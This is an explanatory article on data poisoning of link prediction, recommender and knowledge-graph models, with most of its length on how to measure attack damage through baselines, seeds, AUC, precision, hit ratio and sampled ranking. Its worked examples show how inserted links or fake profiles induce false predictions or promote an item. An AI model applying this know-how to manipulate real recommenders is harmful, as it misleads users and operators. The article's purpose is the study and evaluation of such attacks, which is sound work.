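# Poisoning attacks on link prediction and recommendation models: how false links are induced and how the error is measured

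## How models predict links, and what it means to poison them

Link prediction is the task of estimating which pairs of things in a network have a connection missing from the data, or will form one later. Social networks use it to suggest friends, shops use it to suggest products, and biologists use it to decide which drug interactions to test. The models learn from recorded connections, and anyone who can open an account can often add to the record. In data poisoning, an attacker changes a small part of this record before training so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. The model may predict a friendship between two strangers, recommend an obscure product to thousands of people, or become less accurate overall.

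### Graphs and link scores

A graph is a set of nodes (or vertices) and a set of links (or edges), each joining two nodes. The nodes can stand for people, papers, proteins or products. To compute with a graph, researchers write it as an adjacency matrix $A$, a square table with one row and one column per node, where $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the observed links as a subset of the true ones, so a zero can mean either that two nodes have no link or that nobody recorded their link.

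A link prediction model gives each unlinked pair a number, its link score. The predicted links can be all the pairs that score above a threshold, or the top pairs in a ranked list. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004) used ranking in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*. They took co-authorship networks from five fields of physics, gave each method the papers from 1994 to 1996, and tested how well it predicted which authors who had not yet written together would do so in 1997 to 1999. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the field. The better methods were right 40 to 50 times as often, but most of their top-ranked pairs were still wrong. A model trained on a clean graph therefore makes many false predictions without any attack, and only the additional ones can be attributed to an attacker.

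The simplest score is the number of neighbours that two nodes have in common. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg note that this is the inner product of the nodes' rows in the adjacency matrix (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). Suppose A, B and C all know each other, and D, E and F all know each other, with no links between the groups. A's neighbours are B and C, and D's are E and F, so the pair A–D scores 0. Adding the links A–E and A–F changes A's row from (0,1,1,0,0,0) to (0,1,1,0,1,1), while D's row stays at (0,0,0,0,1,1), so the score rises to 2. With a threshold of 2, the method now predicts a link between A and D, but no others, since B–E, B–F, C–E and C–F rise only to 1. This is a very small but complete poisoning attack, and it leaves the A–D entry itself unchanged.

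### Recommendation and knowledge graphs as link prediction

A recommendation model does the same job on a user-item graph, in which every link runs between a user and an item that the user has bought, rated or viewed. Three users and four films make a small example:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| User 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |

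Each 1 is a link and each question mark is an unlinked pair. The model scores the question marks in a user's row and recommends the films with the highest scores. A user and a film can't have common neighbours, because a user's neighbours are films and a film's neighbours are users. The nearest equivalent is to count routes of three links. User 1 has two routes to Film 3 (through Film 1 or Film 2, then User 2) and none to Film 4, so Film 3 ranks first. An attacker can promote Film 4 by adding a fake profile, which is an invented user with a list of films they have supposedly watched. If the list contains Films 1, 2 and 4, User 1 gains two routes to Film 4, which then ties with Film 3.

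In a knowledge graph, the nodes are entities such as people, places and companies, and each link is a triple (head, relation, tail), with the relation as its label. Sun and colleagues give the example of the query (Kobe Bryant, work for, ?), for which the model scores the candidate tails and should rank the Los Angeles Lakers first. The model scores the whole triple because the same two entities may be linked by one relation and not by another. Direction also matters, since swapping the head and tail in this example would make the triple false.

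### The model families

Neighbour counting needs no training. Some versions are weighted, so that a shared neighbour counts for less the more links it has. The Adamic–Adar score sums $1/\log(\text{degree})$ over the shared neighbours, where a node's degree is its number of links. The resource allocation score sums $1/\text{degree}$ instead, so a shared neighbour with 1,000 links adds 0.001.

Most other models represent each node by an embedding, a list of numbers (often 16 to 128 of them), and compute the score of a pair from the two nodes' embeddings. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) learns the embeddings with a method borrowed from language modelling. It starts many short random walks at every node, treats each walk as a sentence whose words are nodes, and fits the embeddings so that each node's embedding predicts the nodes near it in the walks. Nodes with similar neighbourhoods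 end up with similar embeddings, even if they aren't linked. *node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) added settings that control how far the walks tend to stray from their starting point.

LINE usually appears in the same list, although it takes no walks. Tang, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *LINE*, sample links one at a time and fit two sets of embeddings, one that brings linked nodes together and one that brings together nodes with the same neighbours. The difference from DeepWalk is smaller than it looks. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, showed that DeepWalk, LINE and node2vec all implicitly factorise a matrix computed from the graph, which means that they look for short lists of numbers whose products reproduce its entries. For the shared-neighbour version of LINE, the target for each linked pair is

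$$x_i \cdot y_j = \log\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)\,A_{ij}}{b\,d_i\,d_j}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of node $i$, $y_j$ is a second embedding for node $j$ in its role as a neighbour, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two nodes' degrees, $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the sum of all degrees, and $b$ is the number of random pairs that the method samples as counterexamples to each real link. A new link at node $i$ thus does more than fill one cell of the matrix. It also raises $d_i$, which lowers the target for every link that $i$ already had. ($\mathrm{vol}(G)$ grows too, but in a large graph hardly at all.)

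Graph neural networks compute a node's embedding by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and *Heuristic Methods are Good Teachers to Distill MLPs for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) ranks them as the state of the art for link prediction. Papers on poisoning repeatedly use the graph autoencoder from Kipf and Welling's *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016). Its encoder gives each node an embedding $z_i$ by combining features from nodes up to two links away. Its decoder turns the dot product of two embeddings into a link probability, $\sigma(z_i \cdot z_j)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the encoder so that these probabilities match the adjacency matrix as closely as possible. The variational version, VGAE, learns a mean and a spread for each embedding instead of fixed values.

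The standard model for recommendation is matrix factorisation, which gives every user and item an embedding and scores each user-item pair by the dot product of their embeddings. The training rule in *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking, 2012) penalises the model when an item outside the user's history outranks one inside it. *Revisiting BPR* (2024) explains that this is preferable to fitting each cell of the user-item table separately because a recommender has to order items and does not need an exact value for each.

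LightGCN again uses the graph to compute embeddings. In each of a few rounds, it updates each user's embedding from those of the user's items, and each item's embedding from those of its users. Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023) describe in their replication study, *LightGCN*, how the model drops the non-linear steps of earlier graph recommenders and combines linked embeddings only by weighted addition. Therefore, within a few rounds, a fake profile linked to a popular film can affect the embeddings of real users who watched it.

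Knowledge graph embeddings represent relations as well as entities. In TransE, one of the simplest models, a triple scores well if the head's embedding plus the relation's embedding is close to the tail's. Other models replace the addition with a product or a small neural network. Every triple with the relation "work for" helps set that relation's embedding, so a false triple about one employer can shift the scores for others, though in a large graph a single triple usually shifts them only slightly.

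### Poisoning and evasion

In all these families, the score of a pair depends on links elsewhere in the graph. Prediction requires this dependence, which also lets an attacker change a pair's score by altering other links. The attacker can do this before or after training.

An evasion attack takes place after training. The attacker leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters the input it uses to make a prediction. In *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, Li, Pang and Wang (2024) attacked models that read ten successive snapshots of a network and predict the next one. At each step their program adds one link and deletes another throughout the snapshots, submits the altered sequence to the trained model, and learns from how much the prediction worsens.

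In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training graph before the victim model, the one whose errors matter, learns from it. In *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) alter the adjacency matrix and then train a VGAE on the result.

Poisoning and evasion are harder to separate in link prediction than in, say, image classification, because the graph used to train the model is often also its input at prediction time. In a graph autoencoder, an inserted link can change both the encoder's weights during training and which nodes' features the encoder mixes afterwards. An experiment that alters the graph but keeps the old weights measures only the second effect, so it is an evasion experiment even if the paper calls it poisoning. DeepWalk's embeddings come only from training, so a new link has no effect until someone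 retrains the model. Neighbour counting involves no training, so the distinction does not apply to it.

### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, distinguish two kinds of attack. In an integrity attack, more commonly called a targeted attack, the attacker wants to raise or lower the score of a chosen pair, such as two people in a social network or a customer and a product. In an availability attack, or untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to do worse over a whole test set. Li and colleagues define a targeted attack by whether the model gets the chosen pair wrong, for example by predicting a link between two unrelated nodes. An attack that raises a pair's score a long way but leaves it below the threshold for predicting a link would therefore succeed under the first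 definition of a targeted attack but not the second.

The budget limits how much the attacker may change. It can be a number of links, a share of the links, or a number of fake users. Shares need care. Li, Pang and Wang state part of their limit as a share of all *possible* links, while other work uses a share of the links that exist, and in a sparse graph these are very different quantities. The Facebook graph in the 2018 experiments has 4,039 nodes and 88,234 links. One per cent of its existing links is about 880. One per cent of its possible links is about 81,600, nearly enough to double the graph. (Li, Pang and Wang avoid the problem with a second limit, a small fixed number of changes, and apply whichever is lower.)

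Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box (the model and the data), grey-box (the data only) or black-box (neither in full), but these terms leave out much of what each attack requires. Sun and colleagues compute their changes from the complete adjacency matrix and the formula that DeepWalk or LINE factorises. Li and colleagues assume "limited knowledge" in their VGAE attack, meaning that the attacker does not know the number of layers or the training settings, but the attacker still has the entire graph with all node features and labels. That is reasonable for a public citation network, but for a private social network it would amount to a serious data breach. In the black-box evasion attack, the program can only submit inputs and read predictions, but it learns from a reward that compares each prediction with the true next snapshot, so somebody has to supply that snapshot.

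An attacker who knows the graph can't necessarily edit it. An outsider can usually open accounts and create links from them, but can seldom add a friendship between two other people and almost never delete one. Sun and colleagues introduce their work with an attacker of this kind, who creates malicious users and has them follow others. In their experiments, they give the attacker much more power. A "direct" attacker may change any link that touches either node of the target pair, and an "indirect" attacker may change any link that does not. The indirect attacker can't change the most useful links, but can still add a friendship between two people who have no connection to the attacker.

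In the six-person graph, inserting A–E and A–F requires control of A's account, or of both E's and F's. An outsider without that control would have to create new accounts. If the network counts a one-sided follow as a link, each new account that follows both A and D raises their common-neighbour score by 1. Reaching the threshold of 2 therefore takes two accounts and four links, while the insider needed only two links. Recommendation experiments tend to be closer to what an outsider could do, because a fake profile adds a row to the table without changing anyone else's. Openly edited knowledge graphs are more exposed because anyone can add a triple about two existing entities, and it stays there until an editor removes it.

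### Inserted links, false links and missing relations

The links A–E and A–F in the example are inserted links, which the attacker added to the graph. The link A–D is a false link, which the model predicts between two people who do not know each other. The attacker could not have produced this prediction by inserting A–D directly, because the model scores only unlinked pairs. Sun and colleagues therefore bar their attacker from altering any of the pairs on which they test the model.

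An inserted link can be true. If a fake account follows a singer, the follow really exists, but the model makes an error when it treats the follow as evidence of someone's taste and recommends the singer to real people as a result. In a knowledge graph, however, the inserted triple is usually a false statement itself.

A missing relation is one that exists but isn't recorded in the data. Suppose that B and E have known each other for years but never connected online. Their score rises from 0 on the clean graph to 1 on the poisoned graph, because A has become a neighbour of both. With a threshold of 1, the model would predict a link between them. This prediction is correct, even though poisoning caused it, but an evaluation that relies on the recorded links would count it as an error. Such cases may not be rare. Tang and colleagues write that the observed links in a real network are only a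 small proportion of the true ones, yet the usual test, which Kipf and Welling also used, draws its examples of "no link" at random from the unconnected pairs. Most random pairs in a large sparse graph really are unrelated, so the few mislabelled ones have little effect on the overall result. But a targeted attack on a single pair is judged on that pair alone, so if the two nodes are in fact related, the attacker has induced a true prediction.

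## How the error is measured

Models trained on clean data also make false predictions, so the harm from an attack is measured as the difference between a clean model and a poisoned one. The tester first removes some real links from the graph and keeps them, along with some unlinked pairs, as test pairs. The tester then trains one model on the remaining clean graph. Next, the attacker changes that graph within the budget, leaving the test pairs alone, and the tester trains a second model with the same settings on the result. Both models score the same test pairs.

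Some of the difference arises simply because the graph changed, whichever links the attacker picked. To find out how much, the tester trains a third model after the same number of random changes. Let $m$ be any measure of accuracy and $s$ a random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Over $S$ seeds, the damage due to the attacker's choice of changes is

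$$E=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[\big(m_s^{\text{clean}}-m_s^{\text{poisoned}}\big)-\big(m_s^{\text{clean}}-m_s^{\text{random}}\big)\Big]$$

The clean scores cancel out of this formula, but readers still need them, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is a loss of about 6%, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is a loss of half.

### Random changes and random seeds

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues compared attacks on knowledge graphs with random changes, using the same six seeds for every version of the graph and an unchanged test set. The largest drop came from an attack on 6% of the training triples in WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, which reduced the accuracy of a model called DualE by 44.5%. Random changes to the same number of triples reduced it by 30.9%, so the attacker's choice of changes accounts for less than a third of the drop. For another model,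 RotatE, on the medical graph UMLS, random changes reduced accuracy by 10.1%, while the most damaging of ten attack variants reduced it by only 6.3%.

The random changes should also be of the same kind as the attacker's. Li, Zhuang and colleagues compare their attack on the VGAE with a "null model" that removes links at random and reconnects them elsewhere, which keeps the number of links fixed. This random rewiring induced the chosen false link in 15% to 20% of attempts. Their attack, however, mostly adds links. On the citation network Cora, a 5% budget increased the number of links from 4,488 to 4,656. The extra links alone could explain some of the attack's lead over the null model. Random additions and removals in the same proportions as the attack's would have been a better control.

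A model's score can vary widely with the random seed, even on a clean graph. In *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023) trained each model on clean graphs with ten seeds. On Cora, node2vec's mean reciprocal rank (a ranking measure defined below) averaged 37.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so two runs on the same clean graph could easily differ by ten points. With ten independent clean runs and ten poisoned ones, the difference between the averages would still have a standard error of about four points. Using the same seeds for both sets may reduce this error, though the same seed on a changed graph doesn't guarantee a similar run.

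Taking the clean score from another paper is also risky. Li, Shomer and colleagues got 66.1 for the model Neo-GNN on a collaboration network, where its original paper had reported 57.5. They trace the gap to the original paper's test procedure, which left the validation links (real links set aside for tuning) out of the graph. An attack study that compared its own poisoned run with a published clean score could find eight points of "damage" caused entirely by such a difference in procedure.

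### Counting errors at a threshold

Suppose the model predicts a link for every pair that scores above a threshold. Let $TP$ be the number of held-out links it predicts and $FN$ the number it misses. Let $FP$ be the number of unlinked pairs it wrongly predicts and $TN$ the number it rejects. Then

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{false negative rate}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

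The false positive rate is the share of unlinked pairs that the model wrongly predicts to be linked. Precision is the share of predicted links that are real. In a sparse graph, a model can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because unlinked pairs far outnumber real links.

A graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links has 499,500 possible pairs, of which 494,500 are unlinked. Suppose a tester holds out 500 of the links and the clean model finds 400 of them. Poisoning then raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the model still finds the same 400 links.

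| | Clean graph | Poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False links among all 494,500 unlinked pairs | about 495 | about 1,484 |
| Precision against all unlinked pairs | 45% | 21% |
| Expected false links among 500 random unlinked pairs | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Precision on this balanced test | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The attack adds nearly a thousand false links and halves the precision on the full set of pairs, but it is almost undetectable on a balanced test, which has as many unlinked pairs as held-out links. After the attack, a random sample of 500 unlinked pairs has about a 22% chance of containing no false links. A tester could try to correct for the imbalance by scaling the sampled false positive rate up to 494,500 pairs, but 500 pairs are far too few to estimate a rate of 0.1%.

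Each of the three measures leaves something out. The false negative rate doesn't count false links, and it doesn't change in this example. A false positive rate of 0.3% looks harmless unless the reader knows how many unlinked pairs there are. Precision doesn't count the links that the model misses, so a model that predicts only one link, correctly, has 100% precision. Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the model classifies correctly, is worse than any of them. A model that never predicts a link would be 99.9% accurate on this graph, which is why *Spatiotemporal Link Formation Prediction in Social Learning Networks Using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) rejects accuracy as a measure.

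### Scoring a ranked list

Other measures dispense with a threshold and use only the order of the scores. The most common is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The tester compares held-out links with unlinked pairs, $n$ comparisons in all. If the real link scores higher in $n_1$ of them and ties in $n_2$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{n_1+0.5\,n_2}{n}$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect model. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) still uses it on balanced test sets for the usual reasons, which are that it needs no threshold and has a fixed value for random guessing. It is also practical because a random sample of the unlinked pairs gives an unbiased estimate of it.

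The trouble is that AUC weights the whole ranking evenly, and nearly all of a link prediction ranking consists of pairs nobody will ever look at. In the example above, no more than 0.3% of the unlinked pairs can outscore any of the 400 links that the poisoned model finds. Those 400 links therefore take at most $0.8\times0.003=0.0024$ off the AUC. If the other 100 keep their places, the attack triples the number of false links and costs the model less than a quarter of a point out of 100. *Joint Subgraph-to-Subgraph Transitions* (2020) warns that a high AUC can coexist with more false links than true ones in this way. (It then reports AUC all the same, so that readers can compare it with earlier work.)

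Average precision gives more weight to the top. The tester goes down the ranking and records the precision $P_i$ and recall $R_i$ at each place $i$, where recall is the share of real links found so far:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_i (R_i-R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each rank that holds a real link. It is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, and both depend on how many unlinked pairs are in the test. A model with an average precision of 0.95 on a balanced test may therefore score much lower on the full graph, where unlinked pairs usually far outnumber linked ones.

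Mean reciprocal rank and Hits@K look at where each of $N$ held-out links lands among its competitors:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i},\qquad \text{Hits@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\text{rank}_i\le K)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Mean reciprocal rank is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Pushing a true answer from first place to second lowers its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while pushing it from 100th to 1,000th lowers it by only 0.009, so heavy damage further down the list can have little effect on the mean. Hits@K changes only when a true answer moves into or out of the top $K$.

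Papers also use two versions of Hits@K. *Rethinking Link Prediction for Directed Graphs* (2025) defines it by rank, as above. If real links compete with each other in a single ranking, at most 50 of 500 real links can be in the top 50, so the best possible Hits@50 is 10%. *Instance Discrimination for Link Prediction* (2026) counts the real links that outscore the $K$-th best unlinked pair, so the best possible value is 100%. Under this second version, Hits@50 can still be 100% when an attacker pushes 49 false links above every real link, but it falls to zero if the attacker adds a 50th.

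Li, Shomer and colleagues found that ranking pairs by shortest path on a protein network gave an AUC above 99% but a Hits@100 of 0. This is probably because path lengths take only a few values, so real links tie with many unlinked pairs for the top score rather than outscoring them.

Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, ran 25 prediction methods on hundreds of networks and found that different measures often ranked the methods very differently. Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, studied when this happens by ranking 58 methods on 24 networks under different measures. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for reversed ones. AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve mostly agreed on balanced test sets. With ten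 unlinked pairs for every real link, their agreement nearly always fell, in one contact network from 0.73 to 0.48. On a power grid, ranking the methods by precision among the top predictions gave unrelated orders on the balanced and imbalanced tests ($\tau=-0.14$). Ten to one is still mild compared with the 1,000-node example, where the ratio is 989 to one.

*Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026), however, reports consistent trends for AUC, the precision-recall area and a third ranking measure, and so includes only AUC in its main text. These measures may agree in that comparison but not under poisoning, because an attack can concentrate its damage in the few hundred pairs at the top of the list, where AUC is least sensitive. A study that reports only AUC could therefore rank a mild attack above a serious one.

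### Measuring what the attacker wanted

The measures so far show how much worse the model has become at its job. A targeted attacker may not care about that. Someone who wants to promote an item wants to know how many people will see it, which is the hit ratio. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, define it over the real users only, since fake profiles would inflate the count:

$$\text{HR@}K=\frac{\text{real users with the promoted item in their top }K}{\text{all real users tested}}$$

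The hit ratio after an attack should be compared with the clean model's, because a popular item appears in many users' recommendation lists even without an attack. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore report the clean model's hit ratio beside those of the poisoned models in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*. A study should give both as absolute shares of users, because a large relative gain on a tiny hit ratio can represent very few users.

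Hit ratio treats first place and twentieth place alike. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does not. For a single promoted item with rank $r_u$ in the list of user $u$, averaged over the set $U$ of real users, it is

$$\text{NDCG@}K=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{\mathbf{1}(r_u\le K)}{\log_2(r_u+1)}$$

When NDCG is used to score how highly an attack ranks its target item, first place in a user's list counts 1 and twentieth place counts about 0.23. One user who sees the item in first place therefore adds as much to the total as four or five who see it in twentieth, and a reader can't tell from the total which happened. The same papers also use NDCG as an ordinary accuracy measure, computed on items that users really chose. A successful attack raises the first kind of NDCG and may lower the second, so a table headed "NDCG" needs a label showing which kind it reports.

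Prediction shift is the average change in the promoted item's score. With $\hat{s}_{ut}$ for the clean model's score of item $t$ for user $u$, and $\hat{s}'_{ut}$ for the poisoned model's,

$$\text{PS}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(\hat{s}'_{ut}-\hat{s}_{ut}\right)$$

Prediction shift works well for predicted star ratings, where half a star means the same thing before and after the attack, but it can mislead for other kinds of scores. A model trained with BPR learns only the order of items, so the scale of its scores can change from one run to the next. If every item's score rises by 1, the prediction shift is 1 but the recommendations stay the same.

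For target pairs, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{target pairs whose prediction changed as the attacker wanted}}{\text{target pairs attacked}}$$

The success rate counts only predictions that the attack changed, so a false link that the clean model already predicts belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The rate also doesn't show how close each pair was to the threshold before the attack. A pair at 0.49 may cross 0.5 after any retraining, which is one reason why random changes succeed at all. When there are few attempts, each pair has a large effect on the rate. Li, Zhuang and colleagues made 20 attempts per setting, so each pair moves the rate by five percentage points.

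### Which unlinked pairs to test on

The random unlinked pairs usually used for testing are easy to reject. Li, Shomer and colleagues found that almost none of those in three large benchmarks had a neighbour in common. A recommender also has to do something different, which is to choose among plausible friends for one person.

HeaRT, an alternative to testing against random pairs, builds a separate test for each held-out link. For a link between $a$ and $b$, it selects 500 unlinked pairs, half containing $a$ and half containing $b$. It picks pairs that look likely to be linked, based on their resource allocation score, a random-walk measure of closeness and the similarity of the nodes' features. On a large citation network, the best model's mean reciprocal rank falls from just under 90 with random pairs to a little over 20 with HeaRT. The spread in scores between seeds also shrinks, from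 an average of 5.2 points to 0.8 on Cora, so HeaRT might detect weaker attacks than a test with random pairs could.

Random pairs also have a subtler fault, because they favour nodes with few links, while real links by definition favour nodes with many. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), a score based only on the two nodes' degrees reached an AUC of 0.976 against random pairs. It fell to 0.550, close to guessing, against unlinked pairs with roughly the same degrees as the real links. On such a graph, an attack could destroy everything a model has learned except the degrees and still leave it with an AUC of 0.976 on the usual test with random pairs.

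Hard pairs can also bias the results. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) argues that choosing test pairs with the scores under evaluation is circular. Its objection concerns choices that favour a method, but such choices can also put a method at a disadvantage. HeaRT picks unlinked pairs with a high resource allocation score, so that score is bound to do badly on them. *TGSBM* (2026) reports that simple neighbourhood scores "collapse" under HeaRT, and some of that collapse comes from how HeaRT picks the pairs. A poisoning study should therefore choose the hard pairs once, on the clean graph, and use them for every model. If the tester instead picks the pairs that the poisoned model scores highest, the attack will almost always appear to succeed.

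Distance between nodes needs the same care. Kalyani I and colleagues test pairs two steps apart separately from pairs three steps apart, because real new links form mostly at short range. But inserted links shorten paths. In experiments by Li, Zhuang and colleagues on Cora, the average path fell from 6.8 to 6.4 steps at a 5% budget. A set of two-step pairs drawn from the poisoned graph would therefore differ from one drawn from the clean graph, and the two models would be tested on different pairs.

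### Ranking against a sample

Testing a recommender on a million items is slow because it has to rank all of them for every user. Many papers instead rank the relevant item against a small random sample, for example 99 items. Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* that this can reverse which of two recommenders scores higher.

"On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation" gives a toy example with 10,000 items, three recommenders and five test cases. Recommender A ranks the relevant item 100th every time. Recommender C does badly in most cases but ranks it 2nd once, so C is clearly better for anyone who looks only at the top of the list. Average precision over all the items reflects this, at 0.101 for C and 0.010 for A. When the relevant item is ranked against only 99 random items, the order reverses, and A scores 0.630 while C scores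 0.325.

The reason is simple. Let $n$ be the number of items, $r$ the true rank and $m$ the size of the sample. Each random item outranks the relevant one with probability $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so the rank in the sample, $\tilde{r}$, follows

$$\tilde{r}\sim 1+\text{Binomial}\left(m,\ \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)$$

If an item's true rank is $r=100$, only about one of the 99 sampled items will rank ahead of it, so its measured rank will be about 2. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the error is a bias, not noise. AUC is the only measure that sampling doesn't distort. In an experiment on real film ratings, sampling made the worst recommender look like the best on measures that favour the top of the list.

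Sampled tests can make a failed poisoning attack look successful or hide the damage from a successful one. If an attack lifts a product from place 5,000 to place 100 for every user, people who are shown ten recommendations still won't see it, so the true HR@10 is zero before and after. In the sampled test, however, the product moves from about place 50 to about place 2, and HR@10 rises from 0% to 100%. If an untargeted attack instead pushes each user's best item from place 1 to place 100, people who look at ten items no longer see it, but it still ranks in the top ten of the sampled test almost every time.

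Krichene and Rendle recommend ranking everything. If that is impossible, they suggest first scaling the sampled rank back up:

$$\hat{r}=1+\frac{(n-1)(\tilde{r}-1)}{m}$$

This estimate is right on average but coarse. With 99 samples from 10,000 items, a sampled rank of 1 gives an estimate of 1, and a sampled rank of 2 gives 102, with nothing in between. An item whose true rank is 50 will rank first in about 61% of samples. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) derives better estimators, but a poisoning study on a public benchmark rarely needs them, since the catalogues are small enough to rank in full. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) argues for full ranking on graphs that change over time, where the choice of sample can also affect which model scores best.

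### Unlinked pairs that are related

The accuracy measures above count a predicted link as an error if the relation is real but missing from the data. Suppose that 200 of the 495 supposed false links in the 1,000-node example are such relations, and that both models predict them. The clean model's precision is then 67% instead of 45%, and the poisoned model's is 32% instead of 21%. The increase in false links is still 989, because the same 200 pairs are removed from both models' counts. The increase is therefore a more reliable measure of damage than precision, provided that the attack doesn't lead the model to predict many additional missing relations.

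The tester can't tell from the recorded graph whether the newly predicted pairs are truly related. The tester can have people check a random sample of these pairs, or use an artificial graph in which every true relation is known. For a targeted attack on a few dozen pairs, checking every pair by hand is feasible and seems like the minimum to expect.

Recommendation data sometimes includes explicit dislikes, such as one-star ratings, but standard ranking measures ignore them. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) points out that these measures give a disliked item and an unseen item the same score. They would therefore show no more damage from an attack that fills people's lists with items they hate than from one that fills the lists with items they have never tried.

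### Thresholds before and after the attack

The number of false links counted after an attack depends on whether the score threshold is adjusted. Keeping the threshold chosen for the clean model is realistic if the operator never revisits it, but this can overstate the damage. For example, if inserted links raise every score by 0.1, many pairs cross the old threshold even though the ranking hasn't changed.

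Instead of fixing the threshold in advance, a study can pick the best one for each model after seeing the test results. *Privacy utility trade offs for parameter estimation in degree heterogeneous higher order* (2026) does this on clean data, because its scores, which combine precision and recall, were often zero with a fixed threshold. This is defensible for measuring how well a model ranks. In an attack study, however, it corrects the poisoned model in a way no operator could, since the operator doesn't have the test answers. A fairer compromise is to reset the threshold on validation data that the operator would have, including the poison.

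Many services show a fixed number of predictions instead of using a threshold, which can completely change the result. In the 1,000-node example, the clean model predicts about 895 links and the poisoned one about 1,884. If the service shows only the top 895, the number of false links after the attack could be anything from 495 to 895, depending on whether the new false links rank below or above the real ones. In the best case for the operator, the attack has no visible effect. The choice of measure also matters less when the number of predictions is fixed, because the number of real links on the list then determines precision and both error rates. This agrees with the proof by Bi and colleagues that threshold-dependent measures are essentially equivalent.

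### Damage to other pairs

An attack on one pair nearly always changes the scores of other pairs. In the six-person graph, with a threshold of 1 instead of 2, the attacker would have created five predicted links to get one. These side effects matter to an operator because they may reveal the attack, and to a tester because an attack that makes the model predict links everywhere isn't targeted. The simplest check is to report the false positive rate over all pairs the attacker did not choose.

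An average over the whole graph can also miss damage that is severe for a few people. If an attack gives one node 100 false links, the overall false positive rate in the 1,000-node example rises by only 0.02 percentage points, but that person's recommendations may be worthless. A measure per node would catch this. *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) uses one called VCMPR@k:

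$$\text{VCMPR@}k(u)=\frac{t_u(k)}{\min\{k,\,d_{\text{test}}(u)\}}$$

A per-node accuracy score counts how many of the model's $k$ most likely new neighbours of node $u$ are held-out links, $t_u(k)$, and divides by the largest number possible, $\min(k, d_{\text{test}}(u))$, where $d_{\text{test}}(u)$ is the number of held-out links at $u$. Comparing the distribution of this score before and after the attack shows how the damage is spread across nodes. Recommenders need a similar measure, because each promoted item takes up only one place in a list of 20, so average accuracy may barely fall.

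### What a credible result must state

- The clean, poisoned and random-baseline scores themselves, beside any percentage drop.
- The number of seeds and data splits, the spread of the results, and whether the seeds match across versions of the graph.
- How the tester chose the unlinked test pairs, how many there were, and that the attacker could not alter them.
- Whether each rank is among all candidates or a sample, and the size of the sample.
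- The threshold or list length, and when the tester fixed it.
- For a targeted attack, the number of target pairs, what the clean model predicted for them, how anyone knows that they are unrelated, and what happened to the other pairs.

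## How a few changed links alter the trained model

An attacker can change links, but the model's new parameters come from training. To choose the links well, the attacker has to predict how training on the changed graph will turn out. Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)} R\big(\theta^*(\hat G),\hat G\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\hat G)=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta,\hat G)$$

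Here $G$ is the clean graph, $\hat G$ is the poisoned graph, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of all poisoned graphs within the budget. The right side is the ordinary training problem of finding the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the training loss $L$ on the poisoned graph. The left side is the attacker's problem of choosing the poisoned graph whose trained model gives the highest value of some goal $R$.

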